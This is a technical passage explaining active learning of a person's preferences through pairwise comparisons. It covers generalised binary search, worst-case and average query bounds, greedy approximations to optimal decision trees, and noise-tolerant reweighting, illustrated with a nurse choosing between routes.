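The lemma gives a better result than the theorem in this case. Since c* = 0, the learner can set c = 1/r. The second case would then require r < r, which is impossible, so some comparison must have a score of at most 1. That comparison splits the candidates exactly in half if their number is even, and as close to half as possible if it is odd. At worst, 1,000 candidates take ten questions, shrinking to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The theorem's figure is higher because its proof uses a single value of c for the whole search.

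Real routes limit how large a feature difference can be, but this doesn't raise the number of questions needed, because only the direction of the difference matters. Nowak considers questions confined to a cube centred on zero and finds the same bound for rules without a constant term. With a constant term, the learner may need far more questions. Suppose the nurse favours whichever route is shown first by some fixed amount. If that amount is large enough, she may choose the second route only when the feature difference lies in one corner of the cube. A cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners, and in the worst case the learner has to try every corner, or 1,024 questions for ten features.

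### A pool in which some people need every question

A restricted pool may lack the comparisons that the path needs. Dasgupta studies m points on a circle, labelled positive or negative by a line. The line can leave every point negative, or it can cut off any single point as the only positive one. If all the points are negative, the learner can't be sure until it has asked about every one, because any point it skips might be positive.

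To turn these points into comparisons between options with three features, let the pool contain m comparisons with the feature differences

(cos a, sin a, 1)

for m different angles a. A person with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ finds the first option more expensive if

w₁ cos a + w₂ sin a + w₃ > 0

This is the same as testing which side of a line the point (cos a, sin a) lies on. Each comparison therefore corresponds to a point on the unit circle, and each candidate to a line.

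Suppose there are twelve comparisons, each with a different angle a, and the angles are 30 degrees apart. A person with weights (0, 0, −1) gets a total of −1 for every comparison, so she always chooses the first option. A person with weights (cos b, sin b, −0.9), where b is one of the twelve angles, gets a total of cos(a − b) − 0.9. This is 0.1 when a = b, about −0.03 at the two nearest angles, and lower at the rest. She therefore chooses the second option when a = b and the first option in the other eleven comparisons.

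There are twelve candidates of this second kind, one for each angle, and thirteen including the first. Four answers could distinguish all thirteen if the pool had questions that split the remaining candidates roughly in half each time. But if the person's weights are (0, 0, −1), each answer rules out only one alternative, so she has to answer all twelve questions. The hexagon has the same structure. If a seventh candidate gives equal weight to minutes, risk and noise, the learner may need all six comparisons instead of five.

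This pool fails Nowak's condition on the path between comparisons, because any step from a comparison in its original order to one in the reverse order changes at least 11 of the 13 predictions. The other condition still holds, because the learner can show each pair in either order, which keeps c* at zero. With k = 11, the theorem's upper bound is 33 questions, which is useless for a pool of twelve.

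Black, Larsen and colleagues point out in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) that the argument works for any set of distinct points on the circle. The points can all lie on a short arc, so the argument holds even when the line's direction is known almost exactly. A learner that knows the rough ratio of w₁ to w₂ can therefore still need as many questions. According to Dasgupta, a learner that can be wrong about up to k of the m answers still needs on the order of m/k questions.

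The learner can avoid this difficulty by asking about pairs outside the pool, if that is allowed. In the example with twelve angles, the feature difference (cos 15°, sin 15°, 0.1) splits the thirteen candidates into groups of six and seven. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) prove a general result in *Point Location and Active Learning*. For any pool of n comparisons with d features, a learner that may ask about other feature differences can work out every answer in the pool, with high probability, after on the order of d × log² d × log n questions. The lower bound is on the order of d log n. Their result holds for any weights, whereas Nowak's theorem requires the person's weights to be on the learner's list.

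### What the average hides

Few of the answer patterns on the circle are this hard. The positive points always form one unbroken run, so there are m(m − 1) + 2 patterns, or 9,902 for 100 points. Dasgupta shows that the number of comparisons needed, averaged over these patterns, grows only in proportion to log m.

A learner can achieve this by asking about one point and then looking for the other label, first at widely spaced points and then at closer and closer ones. If the other label covers a run of s points, finding it takes up to about 2m/s questions. Two binary searches then find the ends of the run, using about log₂ s questions each. Only very short runs require many questions. For 100 points, Dasgupta's formula gives an average of at most about 26 questions, although a few patterns need all 100.

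This average counts each pattern equally, rather than each person. If |w₃| is greater than the length of the vector (w₁, w₂), the person gives the same answer to every comparison in the pool. All such people share just two of the 9,902 patterns. But if the three weights are equally likely to point in any direction, about 29% of people are in this group, and the learner needs all 100 questions to identify either pattern with certainty. The average over people is then at least 29 questions, and it grows in proportion to the size of the pool.

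For some sets of candidates, the average number of questions is high even when every pattern counts equally. In Dasgupta's example, any d of the m points may be the positive ones, and the average is at least m/8 questions whenever d is at least 2 and m is at least 2d.

Suppose a nurse follows the hospital's guidelines in all but two of 100 comparisons, and her two exceptions follow no pattern. There are 4,950 possible pairs of exceptions, so the lower bound from counting answers is 13 questions. But the learner has to find both exceptions without any hint about where they are, which takes about 67 questions on average, whatever order it asks them in. The m/8 bound is only 12.5 here, so it also falls far below the number of questions needed.

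In both examples, the difficulty comes from the pool, which is the same for every learner, and not from generalised binary search. Nowak gives a similar case in which each candidate is positive on a separate interval of a line, and no method does better than trying the intervals one by one. If the learner could ask whether the right interval lies within a larger region, about log₂ N questions would be enough.

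### Restricted pools that are still manageable

Nowak's theorem can also be too pessimistic about a pool. One example is the earlier circle with 100 points, restricted to the 5,100 candidates that label between 25 and 75 of the points positive. Even for two adjacent points, 51 candidates label the first negative and the second positive, and another 51 do the reverse. This makes k so large that the theorem's upper bound is at least 400 questions, four times the number of points in the pool.

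14 questions are enough. The learner first asks about four points that are 25 places apart. Every run of positive or negative points is at least 25 long, so each run includes at least one of the four. This leaves two places where the label changes, each with 25 possible positions, and binary search finds each one in at most five questions. The lower bound for 5,100 candidates is 13.

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems*, replace the k-neighborly condition with one that covers this case. Any number of candidates may predict different answers to two neighbouring comparisons, provided that the rest of the pool can divide those candidates further. Specifically, for any group of two or more candidates that all predict one answer to the first comparison and the other answer to the second, some comparison in the pool must put at least a fraction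 α of the group on each side. A problem is *split-neighborly* if a chain of such neighbours connects every pair of comparisons.

On the circle, every candidate that separates two adjacent points has one end of its positive run between them. These candidates differ only in where the other end of the run is, so they can be ordered by that end, and each other point in the pool splits the order in two. For any group of these candidates, some point puts at least a third of the group on each side, so α is 1/3.

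Mussmann and Liang then prove that each answer in generalised binary search removes at least a fraction

β = min{ c, 1/(1/α + 2) }

of the remaining candidates. Here c measures balance on a different scale from Nowak's. For some way of drawing comparisons, every candidate must predict each answer with a probability of at least c. In the circle example c is 1/4 and α is 1/3, so β is 1/5. The number of questions is then at most 3.2 log₂ N. For 5,100 candidates the exact formula gives 39, which is far from the 14 that suffice but much better than 400.

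The theorem still needs the balance condition. Without it, the candidates with a single exception are allowed again, and every learner needs at least a number of questions proportional to m. When the options have three features, the condition excludes everyone who cares mostly about the third, which may be a large group. Balance alone is also not enough because, as Dasgupta notes, adding one dimension and one extra point to his circle makes the difficult candidates balanced.

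Knowing more about the person can also make a restricted pool manageable. Suppose that all comparisons in the pool differ by one unit in the third feature, and that the direction of (w₁, w₂) is one of D known possibilities, for example because nurses on each of D wards trade minutes against noise in a known way. Each direction orders the comparisons so that the answers change only once. The learner could run a separate binary search for each order, which takes about D log n questions for a pool of n comparisons.

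Black and colleagues reduce this to O(D + log n) and prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Their method works because a single answer can give information about several orders at once. With a fixed number of questions, it either rules out one direction or removes a constant fraction of the comparisons still in doubt. For 50 directions and 1,000 comparisons, D log₂ n is about 500 and D + log₂ n is about 60, ignoring the constant factors in both results.

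### Ranking a list of options

The pool often consists of all the pairs from one list of n options, and the goal is to learn how the person would rank the whole list. Without any information about the options, all n! = n × (n − 1) × ... × 1 orders are possible, so the learner needs at least log₂ n! questions, which grows like n log₂ n. For 100 options, that minimum is 525. Ordinary sorting algorithms come close to this number, so a learner can do much better only if it can rule out most orders in advance.

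Features make this possible, as in the ideal-point model of Jamieson and Nowak, where the person prefers whichever option is closer to her ideal point in d dimensions. They also assume no ties and no special alignment among the options. Her answer to a comparison then shows which side of the line halfway between the two options (or plane, in three dimensions) her ideal point is on. Together, these lines divide the space into regions, each corresponding to one possible order of the options.

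The number of regions, Q(n, d), follows from adding the options one at a time. The last option adds n − 1 new lines, one for each earlier option. The others cut each new line into Q(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. This gives

Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) × Q(n − 1, d − 1)

with Q(1, d) = 1 and Q(n, 0) = 1. With three options on a line, the formula gives four possible orders instead of six, because the middle option can never come last. For large n, the number of orders grows like n^(2d), so the lower bound is about 2d log₂ n questions. With 100 options in a plane there are about 12 million possible orders. That may seem like a lot, but 24 questions could in principle distinguish them, compared with 525 for an unstructured list.

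Linear costs with two features allow even fewer orders, because only the direction of the weights matters. The 4,950 pairs from 100 routes divide the circle of directions into at most 9,900 sectors. As before, the first answer rules out half the circle, and binary search then finds the right sector. At most 14 questions are therefore enough to learn how the person ranks all 100 routes.

In the ideal-point model, the worst case takes many more questions than the lower bound. Jamieson and Nowak place the options along a parabola so that one region has n − 1 sides. If the ideal point is in that region, the learner has to ask about every side, which takes 99 questions for 100 options. They consider such arrangements atypical, so they study the average case.

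The learner adds the options in random order and skips every pair whose result follows from earlier answers. Ranking k options confines the ideal point to one of roughly k^(2d) regions. A new dividing line passes through only about k^(2d−2) of them, so the probability that it cuts the region containing the ideal point is on the order of d/k². The next option adds k such lines, so it needs about d/k questions on average, up to a constant factor. In a space of few dimensions, the hundredth option therefore needs hardly any questions. Summing d/k over all n options gives a total that grows in proportion to d log n.

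This average assumes that all possible orders are equally likely, but real preferences may be concentrated on a few of them. Jamieson and Nowak show that if no order is more than c times as likely as it would be under equal probabilities, the average rises by at most a factor of c.

The method was also tested in simulations with 100 options and 1 to 100 dimensions. The options and the ideal point were drawn at random from a cube, so an order's probability depended on the size of its region. The number of questions never exceeded twice the lower bound.

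The saving shrinks as the number of features grows. With 99 or more features, all 100! orders of 100 options are possible, and the learner again needs at least 525 questions.

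## How close does the even-split rule come to the best possible plan?

In the pool of twelve angles, every learner needs twelve questions in the worst case, so the high count is not a fault of the even-split rule. A fairer test compares the rule with the best plan for the same candidates and pool. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) favours this kind of comparison because the number of questions the best plan needs is a natural measure of a pool's difficulty.

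### Plans as trees

A questioning plan specifies what the learner will ask after every possible sequence of answers, so it is a decision tree with a candidate at each leaf. Its average query count is

Σ P(h) × depth(h)

where depth(h) is the number of questions on the path to candidate h.

The even-split rule builds its tree from the top down. At each fork it considers how evenly a comparison divides the remaining candidates, but not which comparisons will be useful afterwards. This can go wrong even in a small problem. Take eight equally likely candidates, numbered 1 to 8, and a pool of seven comparisons. The candidates that predict the first option are:

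- 1, 2, 3 and 4 in comparison A;
- 1, 2 and 3 in comparison B;
- 4 and 5 in comparison C;
- a single candidate (1, 2, 6 or 7) in each of the other four.

The rule starts with A, which splits the candidates four against four. After either answer, the best remaining comparison separates only one of the four remaining candidates from the other three, so the rule needs 3.25 questions on average. Starting with B, which splits the candidates three against five, reduces the average to 3.125, the lowest possible with this pool, because C can then split the group of five into two and three.

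The loss here is only an eighth of a question, but it can grow in larger problems. Dasgupta describes candidates that form several clusters, each of which the learner could search quickly. The learner may first need a few uneven questions to find the right cluster, but under the even-split rule it instead asks questions that cut across the clusters.

### Why not compute the best tree?

The learner has the candidates, the prior and the pool before it asks anything, so in principle it could compute the best tree in advance. It could start with the smallest groups of candidates, find the best tree for each, and use these to build trees for larger groups. But N candidates form 2^N possible groups, which is about a million for 20 candidates and a 302-digit number for 1,000.

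No known algorithm quickly finds the best decision tree in every case. Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, credit Hyafil and Rivest with proving in 1976 that finding the best tree is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always find it in time bounded by a power of the problem's size, then a huge range of other problems could be solved within such a bound too, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

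The difficulty is clearest when one candidate is far more likely than all the others. Suppose nearly every nurse has the same standard cost function, and the other candidates are rare exceptions. The average number of questions then depends almost entirely on how many it takes to confirm that a nurse has the standard function. That requires ruling out every exception, and each comparison rules out a particular set of them. The best plan therefore uses the fewest comparisons whose sets together include every exception.

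This is the *set cover* problem, which is also NP-hard. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) cites the known result that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cover smaller than about ln n times the minimum for n items, unless all these problems can be solved efficiently. A similar limit applies to questioning plans. With an arbitrary prior over N candidates, no efficient method can guarantee an average number of questions below about ln N times the optimum, which is 6.9 times for 1,000 candidates.

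### Dasgupta's guarantee

The even-split rule comes reasonably close to this limit if no candidate is extremely unlikely. Dasgupta proves that if the best plan takes Q* questions on average, the even-split rule takes at most

4 × Q* × ln(1 / smallest prior probability)

When all N candidates are equally likely, the rule's average is at most 4 ln N times the optimum.

The proof starts from the fact that a short plan needs questions that remove a lot of probability. Suppose that at the start, no comparison in the pool removes more than Δ of the probability on average. The average amount a comparison removes never rises as the remaining set shrinks, so no later question removes more than Δ on average either. A plan that asks Q* questions on average therefore removes at most Q* × Δ on average.

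But to identify candidate h, the plan has to remove all the others, which have a total probability of 1 − P(h). Averaged over the prior, this is 1 − Σ P(h)². Hence Q* × Δ must be at least that large, and some comparison in the pool must remove at least

(1 − Σ P(h)²) / Q*

With eight equally likely candidates and Q* = 3, this is (7/8)/3, or about 0.29. The even-split rule picks the comparison that removes the most, so its first question removes at least this much. In the route example, it removes 0.5.

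The same argument applies to each later remaining set, with two complications. First, the best plan may be slow for the candidates that remain, even though it is fast on average. Dasgupta therefore compares the rule with the best plan's average on that set instead of with Q*. Second, one candidate may have more than half of the remaining probability. Σ P(h)² is then large, so the formula guarantees little, and the next few questions may remove very little probability. But Dasgupta shows that the rule will identify or reject this candidate within roughly the number of questions that the best plan needs for it. Rejecting it removes more than half of the remaining probability at once.

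The logarithm appears because the remaining probability starts at 1 and cannot fall below the smallest prior probability, so it can shrink by a constant factor only about ln(1/smallest prior) times.

### When all candidates are equally likely

Dasgupta also shows that the ratio must grow with the number of candidates, even when all are equally likely. For any N that is a power of two and at least 16, he gives a set of N candidates for which the best plan's average grows like log N and the even-split rule's average is larger by a factor on the order of log N / log log N.

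Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, show that the even-split rule never does worse than that, apart from a constant factor. Their upper bound, as Zhuo and Nagarajan report it, is slightly more than 4 ln N / ln ln N. Adler and Heeringa had already proved a ratio of ln N in 2012 for a rule that, when all questions cost the same, always picks the most even split. The newer bound grows more slowly, but because of the factor of 4 it is smaller only when ln ln N is greater than 4. That takes more than 10²³ candidates, so the older result is more useful for any realistic list.

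Equal probabilities also make it easier to find a nearly optimal plan. Szyfelbein reports that Li and colleagues have an algorithm that finds a plan within a constant factor of the optimum for any number of candidates. Its running time grows faster than any power of the problem's size, but slower than exponentially.

### When a few candidates are very rare

With a skewed prior, the even-split rule can need many more questions on average than the best plan. Dasgupta proves that for any n of at least 2, there is a set of 2n + 1 candidates with such a prior for which the best plan averages fewer than three questions and the even-split rule averages at least n/2.

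The following example has this property. Suppose just over half of all nurses have the standard cost function, and each of ten wards has two exceptions, one on the day shift and one on the night shift. Each exception has a probability of 1/8 on ward 1, and this probability halves with each later ward. The pool contains twelve comparisons, and a nurse with the standard cost function chooses the first option in all of them. In the *day comparison*, all ten day-shift exceptions predict the second option. In the *night comparison*, all ten night-shift exceptions do. The other ten are *ward comparisons*, one for each ward, in which that ward's two exceptions predict the second option.

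Under a good plan, the learner asks the day comparison and then the night comparison. If the nurse chooses the first option both times, she must have the standard cost function. If she chooses the second option either time, the learner goes through the wards from the most common exception to the least common. This plan averages 2.7 questions.

The even-split rule never produces this plan. The comparison for ward 1 separates a probability of 1/4 from the rest, while the day comparison separates slightly less, 1/4 − 1/4096, so the rule selects the ward 1 comparison. If the nurse chooses the first option, the rule selects the ward 2 comparison for the same reason, and so on. A standard nurse has to answer all ten ward comparisons, and the average over all nurses is 6.5 questions. With 100 wards, the rule's average rises to 51.5, while the good plan still averages 2.75.

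These rare candidates contribute almost nothing to the average directly, but they make the day comparison look slightly worse than it is. Kosaraju, Przytycka and Borgstrom analysed the even-split rule in 1999, and *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) describes a remedy from their work. Before applying the rule, the learner raises every prior probability below 1/(N² log N) to that value. The ratio is then proportional to log N for any prior. In the example with ten wards, this small increase for the rarest exceptions makes the day comparison the most even split, so the learner asks it first.

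Very small probabilities can also arise without such a contrived prior. Suppose the weights of a linear cost are equally likely to point in any direction. If two comparisons in the pool have almost the same feature difference, their cuts are nearly parallel, so the candidate between them occupies a very thin wedge and has a very small probability. Gonen and colleagues find that with d features recorded on a scale from −1 to 1 in steps of c, the smallest probability is at least (c/d) to the power d². For steps of 0.01, Dasgupta's ratio is then at most 205 for three features and 2,763 for ten.

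The person's own cost function may be much more probable than this minimum, so Gonen and colleagues modify the rule to give a ratio that depends on that function's probability instead. Their learner stops asking early and predicts the answers to the unasked comparisons by a vote among the remaining candidates.

### Diminishing returns for adaptive plans

Golovin and Krause treat the even-split rule as one case of a more general principle. Suppose a learner can measure the benefit of any set of questions and answers. The measure is *adaptive submodular* if a question's expected benefit never rises as more answers come in:

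benefit(x | more answers) ≤ benefit(x | fewer answers)

The probability of the removed candidates has this property, which Dasgupta needed for his proof. Other examples come from placing sensors that may fail and from choosing people to receive a free product in the hope that they will recommend it. In all these problems, choosing the option with the highest expected benefit now is reasonable, because waiting cannot make an option more valuable.

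This approach also covers learners that apply the rule imperfectly. If each question they ask has at least 1/α of the benefit of the best available question, the guarantee weakens by a factor of α. The same applies to learners with a mistaken prior, where α is at most 4 if every probability they use is between half and twice the true one.

Diminishing returns also save computing time. A comparison's score can't rise from one round to the next, so the learner can skip rescoring any comparison whose old score is below the best new score found so far. In two experiments on choosing sensors, this made the computation about 4 to 40 times faster.

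The original proof about the number of questions contained a mistake, however. Golovin and Krause first claimed that the average was within a logarithmic factor of the optimum, but Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in 2017. The corrected theorem squares the logarithm, which for the even-split rule gives a ratio of

(ln(1 / smallest prior probability) + 1)²

Golovin and Krause say this is weaker than it could be, but that others can extend the analysis more easily. The correction does not affect Dasgupta's separate proof. Later work on adaptive submodularity restored a ratio with a single logarithm. Zhuo and Nagarajan list a ratio of 2 ln(1/smallest prior probability) when all questions cost the same, and 4 ln N when all candidates are equally likely. But they point out that for an arbitrary prior, this approach cannot remove the smallest probability from the ratio.

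### Counting candidates instead of probability

Zhuo and Nagarajan avoid this problem with a different score. For each comparison, they calculate how *many* candidates the answer is expected to remove and divide this by the cost of asking:

score = (expected number of candidates removed) / (cost of the question)

The prior still determines how likely each answer is, but removing an unlikely candidate now counts as much as removing a likely one. If all candidates are equally likely, all questions take the same effort and each question has two possible answers, this rule picks the same questions as the even-split rule.

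They differ in the example with ten wards. The comparison for ward 1 removes 19 candidates with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4, for an average of 6.25. The day comparison removes 11 candidates with probability about 1/4 and 10 with probability about 3/4, for an average of 10.25. The new rule therefore selects the day comparison first and the night comparison next, which is the good plan.

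The rule divides the average number of candidates a question removes by the time the question takes, which matters when some questions take longer than others. Suppose eight equally likely candidates remain, and a pair of full recordings that takes 60 seconds to watch would split them four against four. That removes four candidates per minute. A pair of short clips that takes 20 seconds might split them two against six, which removes only three candidates on average but nine per minute, so the rule picks the short clips. The rule also works for questions with more than two answers. If three answers split the eight candidates into groups of 3, 3 and 2, the question removes 5.25 candidates on average.

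Zhuo and Nagarajan prove that for any prior, any costs and any number of answers, the rule's average cost is at most

8 × (1 + ln N)

times the optimum. In the proof, they compare the probability that their rule is still asking questions after some total cost with the probability that the best plan is still asking after a fixed fraction of that cost. From any remaining set, they follow the best plan, always taking the branch that keeps the most candidates. If at least two candidates survive when the smaller budget runs out, the best plan has not finished for those candidates either. The questions on this path have also removed the rest. At least one of them must therefore have had a good score, and the rule's own choice scores at least as well.

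The logarithm comes from the number of candidates, which falls from N to 1, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how unlikely the rarest candidate is. No efficient method can guarantee a ratio better than about ln N, so the guarantee can be improved by at most a factor of roughly 8. Earlier guarantees for problems this general had much larger constants. For example, a 2009 result by Guillory and Bilmes gives a ratio of 746 for 1,000 candidates, even if all questions cost the same.

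Szyfelbein's method chooses questions in groups, looking for the group with the lowest total cost that together divides the candidates into pieces of at most half the original size. In the ward example, the day and night comparisons form such a group because they divide the 21 candidates into pieces of 10, 10 and 1. Finding the lowest-cost group exactly is too hard in general, so the method accepts pieces of up to 83% of the original size, then repeats the process on the piece that remains. For equally likely candidates, its average is at most 7.3 log₂ N times the best possible average. The same plan's worst case is at most 3.65 log₂ N times the best possible worst case.

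### What the ratios mean in practice

The table gives the highest possible ratio of each method's average to the optimum. All the figures assume that the candidates are equally likely, which is the most favourable case for the formulas that include the smallest prior probability.

| Guarantee | Conditions | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and Heeringa, ln N | equal probabilities, two answers | 7 | 14 |
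| Dasgupta, 4 ln(1/smallest prior) | two answers, equal costs | 28 | 55 |
| Golovin and Krause, (ln(1/smallest prior) + 1)² | two answers, equal costs | 63 | 219 |
| Zhuo and Nagarajan, 8(1 + ln N) | none | 63 | 119 |
| Szyfelbein, 7.3 log₂ N | equal probabilities | 73 | 146 |

These ratios are too large to predict how many questions a nurse would have to answer. If the best plan for 1,000 candidates averages 10 questions, Zhuo and Nagarajan's bound guarantees only that the even-split rule averages at most 633. Since 999 questions are always enough, the bound adds no information when the best plan averages 16 or more.

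The guarantees are more useful for ruling out very high question counts in large problems. With 1,000 wards instead of ten, the even-split rule averages about 500 questions. The 2025 bound limits the new rule to about 190, and the rule actually averages 2.75.

For a particular set of candidates and a particular pool, a designer can get a much better estimate of the gap without asking anyone any questions. The designer simulates the rule once for each candidate, averages the question counts weighted by the prior, and divides by the lower bound, which is the entropy of the prior. On the ward for frail patients, this puts the even-split rule within about 1% of the optimum. The ratio can overstate the gap but never understate it. In the hexagon, for example, it is 1.29 even though no other order of questions would do better.

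## What happens when some answers are wrong?

The question counts given so far hold only if the person never makes a mistake, because under strict elimination one wrong answer permanently removes the true candidate.

In the earlier route example with eight candidates, suppose the true value is t = 5/16. The first comparison has its threshold at 8/16, so the person should choose the faster route. If she misreads the screen and chooses the safer one, the learner removes 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16 and searches among the other four. She answers the next two comparisons correctly, choosing the faster route both times, which leaves only 9/16. That estimate implies that one risk point is worth about 1.3 minutes to her, when the true figure is about 0.45.

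Her later answers don't reveal the mistake. Under the even-split rule, she compares only pairs that the remaining candidates rank differently, so either answer fits at least one candidate and the set never becomes empty. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.2, all three are right only 51% of the time. That error rate is plausible, since people comparing distances between cities in the experiment by Shah and colleagues were wrong 17% of the time.

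### Two models of mistakes

In the simplest model, every answer has the same error rate, α. Nowak also lets the rate differ between comparisons, with α as the highest rate, as long as α is below 1/2. He assumes errors are independent, so when a question is repeated, the chance of an error doesn't depend on whether the earlier answer was wrong.

In the *Bradley-Terry model*, the error rate depends on how far apart the two costs are:

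P(person chooses the first option) = 1 / (1 + e^(cost of first − cost of second))

The nurse with weights of 1 and 3 faced one route that cost 16 and another that cost 14. Under this model, she picks the higher-cost route 12% of the time. With a cost difference of 5 she would do so less than 1% of the time, and with a difference of 0.1 almost half the time. Mistakes are therefore most likely on *near-ties*, pairs of options whose costs are almost equal.

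The scale of the weights now describes how consistently the person answers. Doubling both weights doubles the cost difference to 4 and cuts the error rate to 2%, so larger weights mean a more consistent person. The learner's choice among equivalent pairs also matters. Feature differences of (−4, 2) and (−8, 4) make the same cut, but the second pair has twice the difference in cost, so the nurse is less likely to get it wrong.

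The two models have different consequences for choosing questions. Under a fixed error rate, an even split is still the most informative, but each answer is worth less. With a rate of 0.2, a four-against-four split gives 0.28 bits instead of 1, and a one-against-seven split gives 0.13 instead of 0.54. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split may be only a near-tie, and the answer is then close to a coin toss. (This is one argument for letting people say that two options are about equal.)

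### Repeated asking

One remedy is to ask each question several times and accept the majority answer. Nowak uses this *repeated asking* as a benchmark for a better method. Suppose the even-split rule would need q questions without errors, and the learner accepts a probability δ of ending with the wrong candidate. It is enough to ask each question R times, where

R ≥ ln(q/δ) / (1/2 − α)²

The probability that a majority is wrong falls exponentially as R grows. All q majorities have to be right, so the formula allows each one a failure probability of δ/q. For the eight route candidates, q is 3. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 46 repeats of each question, or 138 answers in total.

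The required number of repeats rises steeply as α approaches 1/2. If one of the three comparisons is a near-tie with an error rate of 0.45, the formula gives 1,638 repeats. A learner that doesn't know q in advance also has to use the worst possible value of q, which is close to the number of candidates.

The same approach works for any questioning plan. According to Li and colleagues, Kääriäinen showed in 2006 how to turn a plan that needs C error-free answers into one that tolerates errors and needs on the order of C log C log log C answers. The error rates can vary between comparisons and between candidates, as long as they all stay below 1/2 by a fixed margin.

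### Reweighting

Repeated asking spends as many answers on an easy decision as on a hard one, and then treats a narrow majority as certain. Nowak, in *Noisy Generalized Binary Search*, keeps every candidate instead and changes its weight after each answer. (His papers use the abbreviation NGBS for both methods, so the names *repeated asking* and *reweighting* are clearer.)

The learner first picks an assumed error rate, β, between 0 and 1/2. After each answer it multiplies a candidate's weight by

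- 1 − β if the candidate predicted the answer;
- β if it predicted the other one.

It then rescales the weights so they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule for a person who errs with probability β. The next comparison is the one that divides the total weight most evenly. The learner's best guess at any time is the candidate with the largest weight.

The eight route candidates start with a probability of 0.125 each. With β = 0.2, after the first answer, the four that predicted it have a probability of 0.2 each and the other four have 0.05 each.

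Suppose the person makes the same mistake as before, so the true candidate, 5/16, is among the four with a weight of 0.05. The pairs with thresholds at 10/16 and 12/16 now divide the weight equally well. If the learner asks about 10/16 and she correctly chooses the faster route, 9/16 has the largest weight, 0.36. The pair at 8/16 then splits the weight most evenly, so the learner asks about it again. This time she chooses the faster route, which cancels her earlier answer. Five candidates, including the true one, now have a weight of 0.17 each, and the other three have 0.04 each. Under strict elimination, the learner would have settled on the wrong candidate after three answers.

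If all candidates start with equal weights, a candidate's weight after any number of answers is proportional to

(β / (1 − β)) ^ (number of answers that contradict it)

When the assumed error rate β is 0.2, each answer that contradicts a candidate divides its weight by four relative to candidates that agree with the answer. The candidate with the fewest contradictions has the highest weight whatever β is, so β affects only the learner's confidence and the choice of the next question.

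### Choosing the assumed error rate

Nowak's guarantee requires β to be higher than the true error rate α, because otherwise a wrong answer lowers the true candidate's weight too much. His proof tracks the odds against the true candidate, which are the total weight of all the other candidates divided by the true candidate's weight. For eight candidates with equal weight, the odds start at 7. The table shows how they change after the first answer if α is 0.2.

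| Assumed error rate | Odds after a correct answer | Odds after a wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 39 | 10.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 19 | 7 |
| 1/3 | 5 | 11 | 6.2 |
| 0.45 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 |

The average odds get worse if the learner assumes too low an error rate, and stay at 7 if it assumes exactly the right one. They fall fastest when the assumed rate is 1/3. When it is close to 1/2, the learner almost ignores the answers.

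A learner that knows the error rate still need not assume a higher one. With β = 0.2, the weights are the correct posterior probabilities, and the odds improve from 7 to 4 four times out of five. The average stays the same only because the occasional wrong answer raises the odds so much. Assuming an error rate of 1/3 makes the proof work and offers some protection if the designer has underestimated how often people make mistakes.

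### A coin toss between neighbouring comparisons

Nowak found that the plain version of reweighting can slow down once one candidate has most of the weight. Suppose 5/16 has a weight of 0.9. For every comparison, at least 0.9 of the weight is then on candidates that predict the same answer. The learner can foresee most answers, so it learns little from them.

He therefore changes how the learner picks a question in this situation. The pairs with thresholds at 4/16 and 6/16 are in neighbouring cells, meaning that only the candidate 5/16 predicts different answers for them. Most of the weight is on candidates that predict the safer route for the first pair, and most is on candidates that predict the faster route for the second. The learner tosses a coin to decide which pair to ask about.

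If the leading candidate is wrong, the true one gives the same prediction for both pairs. For one of them, more than half of the weight predicts the opposite. The coin selects that pair half the time, so on average at least a quarter of the weight is at risk of losing ground to the true candidate. This is the source of the 1/4 in Nowak's bound. After n answers, the probability that the learner's best guess is wrong is at most

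N × e^(−λn)

where N is the number of candidates and

λ = m × (β − α) × (1 − 2β) / (β × (1 − β))

Here m is the smaller of 1/4 and (1 − c*)/2, and c* is the coherence parameter from the error-free case. When β = α, λ is zero, which matches the unchanged average in the table.

The theorem also requires the problem to be 1-neighborly, which is true for linear costs when the learner may ask about any feature difference. Without this condition, an answer can support other candidates almost as much as the true one. The pool of twelve angles fails this condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

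### How many answers the bounds require

The eight route candidates meet both conditions, with c* = 0 because the learner can show each pair in either order. With α = 0.2 and β = 1/3, λ is 0.05. The learner then needs about 102 answers to reach 95% confidence, compared with 138 for repeated asking.

Information theory gives a rough estimate of how many answers the learner needs. With an error rate of 0.2, each answer carries at most 0.28 bits. Identifying one of eight candidates takes 3 bits, so the learner needs about 3/0.28 ≈ 11 answers. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) uses the same ratio in its lower bound for finding a position in an ordered list when some comparisons are wrong.

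The next table compares these figures for larger problems, assuming that an even split is always available. The "exact" column gives the smallest number of answers that makes repeated asking 95% reliable, calculated directly from the probability of a wrong majority.

| Candidates | Repeated asking, bound | Repeated asking, exact | Reweighting, bound | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 138 | 33 | 102 | 11 |
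| 1,000 | 590 | 150 | 199 | 36 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,340 | 380 | 337 | 72 |

For eight candidates, 11 repeats of each question are enough. The formula for R gives 46 because it relies on an inequality that holds for any error rate below 1/2 but is far from tight at 0.2. If the learner also stops repeating a question once it has received the same answer six times, it needs about 22 answers in total on average.

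The bound for reweighting is loose for other reasons. Nowak counts the learner as wrong whenever the true candidate has less than half of the weight, even if it has more weight than any other candidate. He then bounds the probability of this by the average odds, which a few unlucky runs of mistakes can dominate. He also assumes the worst possible distribution of weights at every step. In the table of odds, the first answer cuts the average by 11% when β = 1/3, but the bound allows for only 5%.

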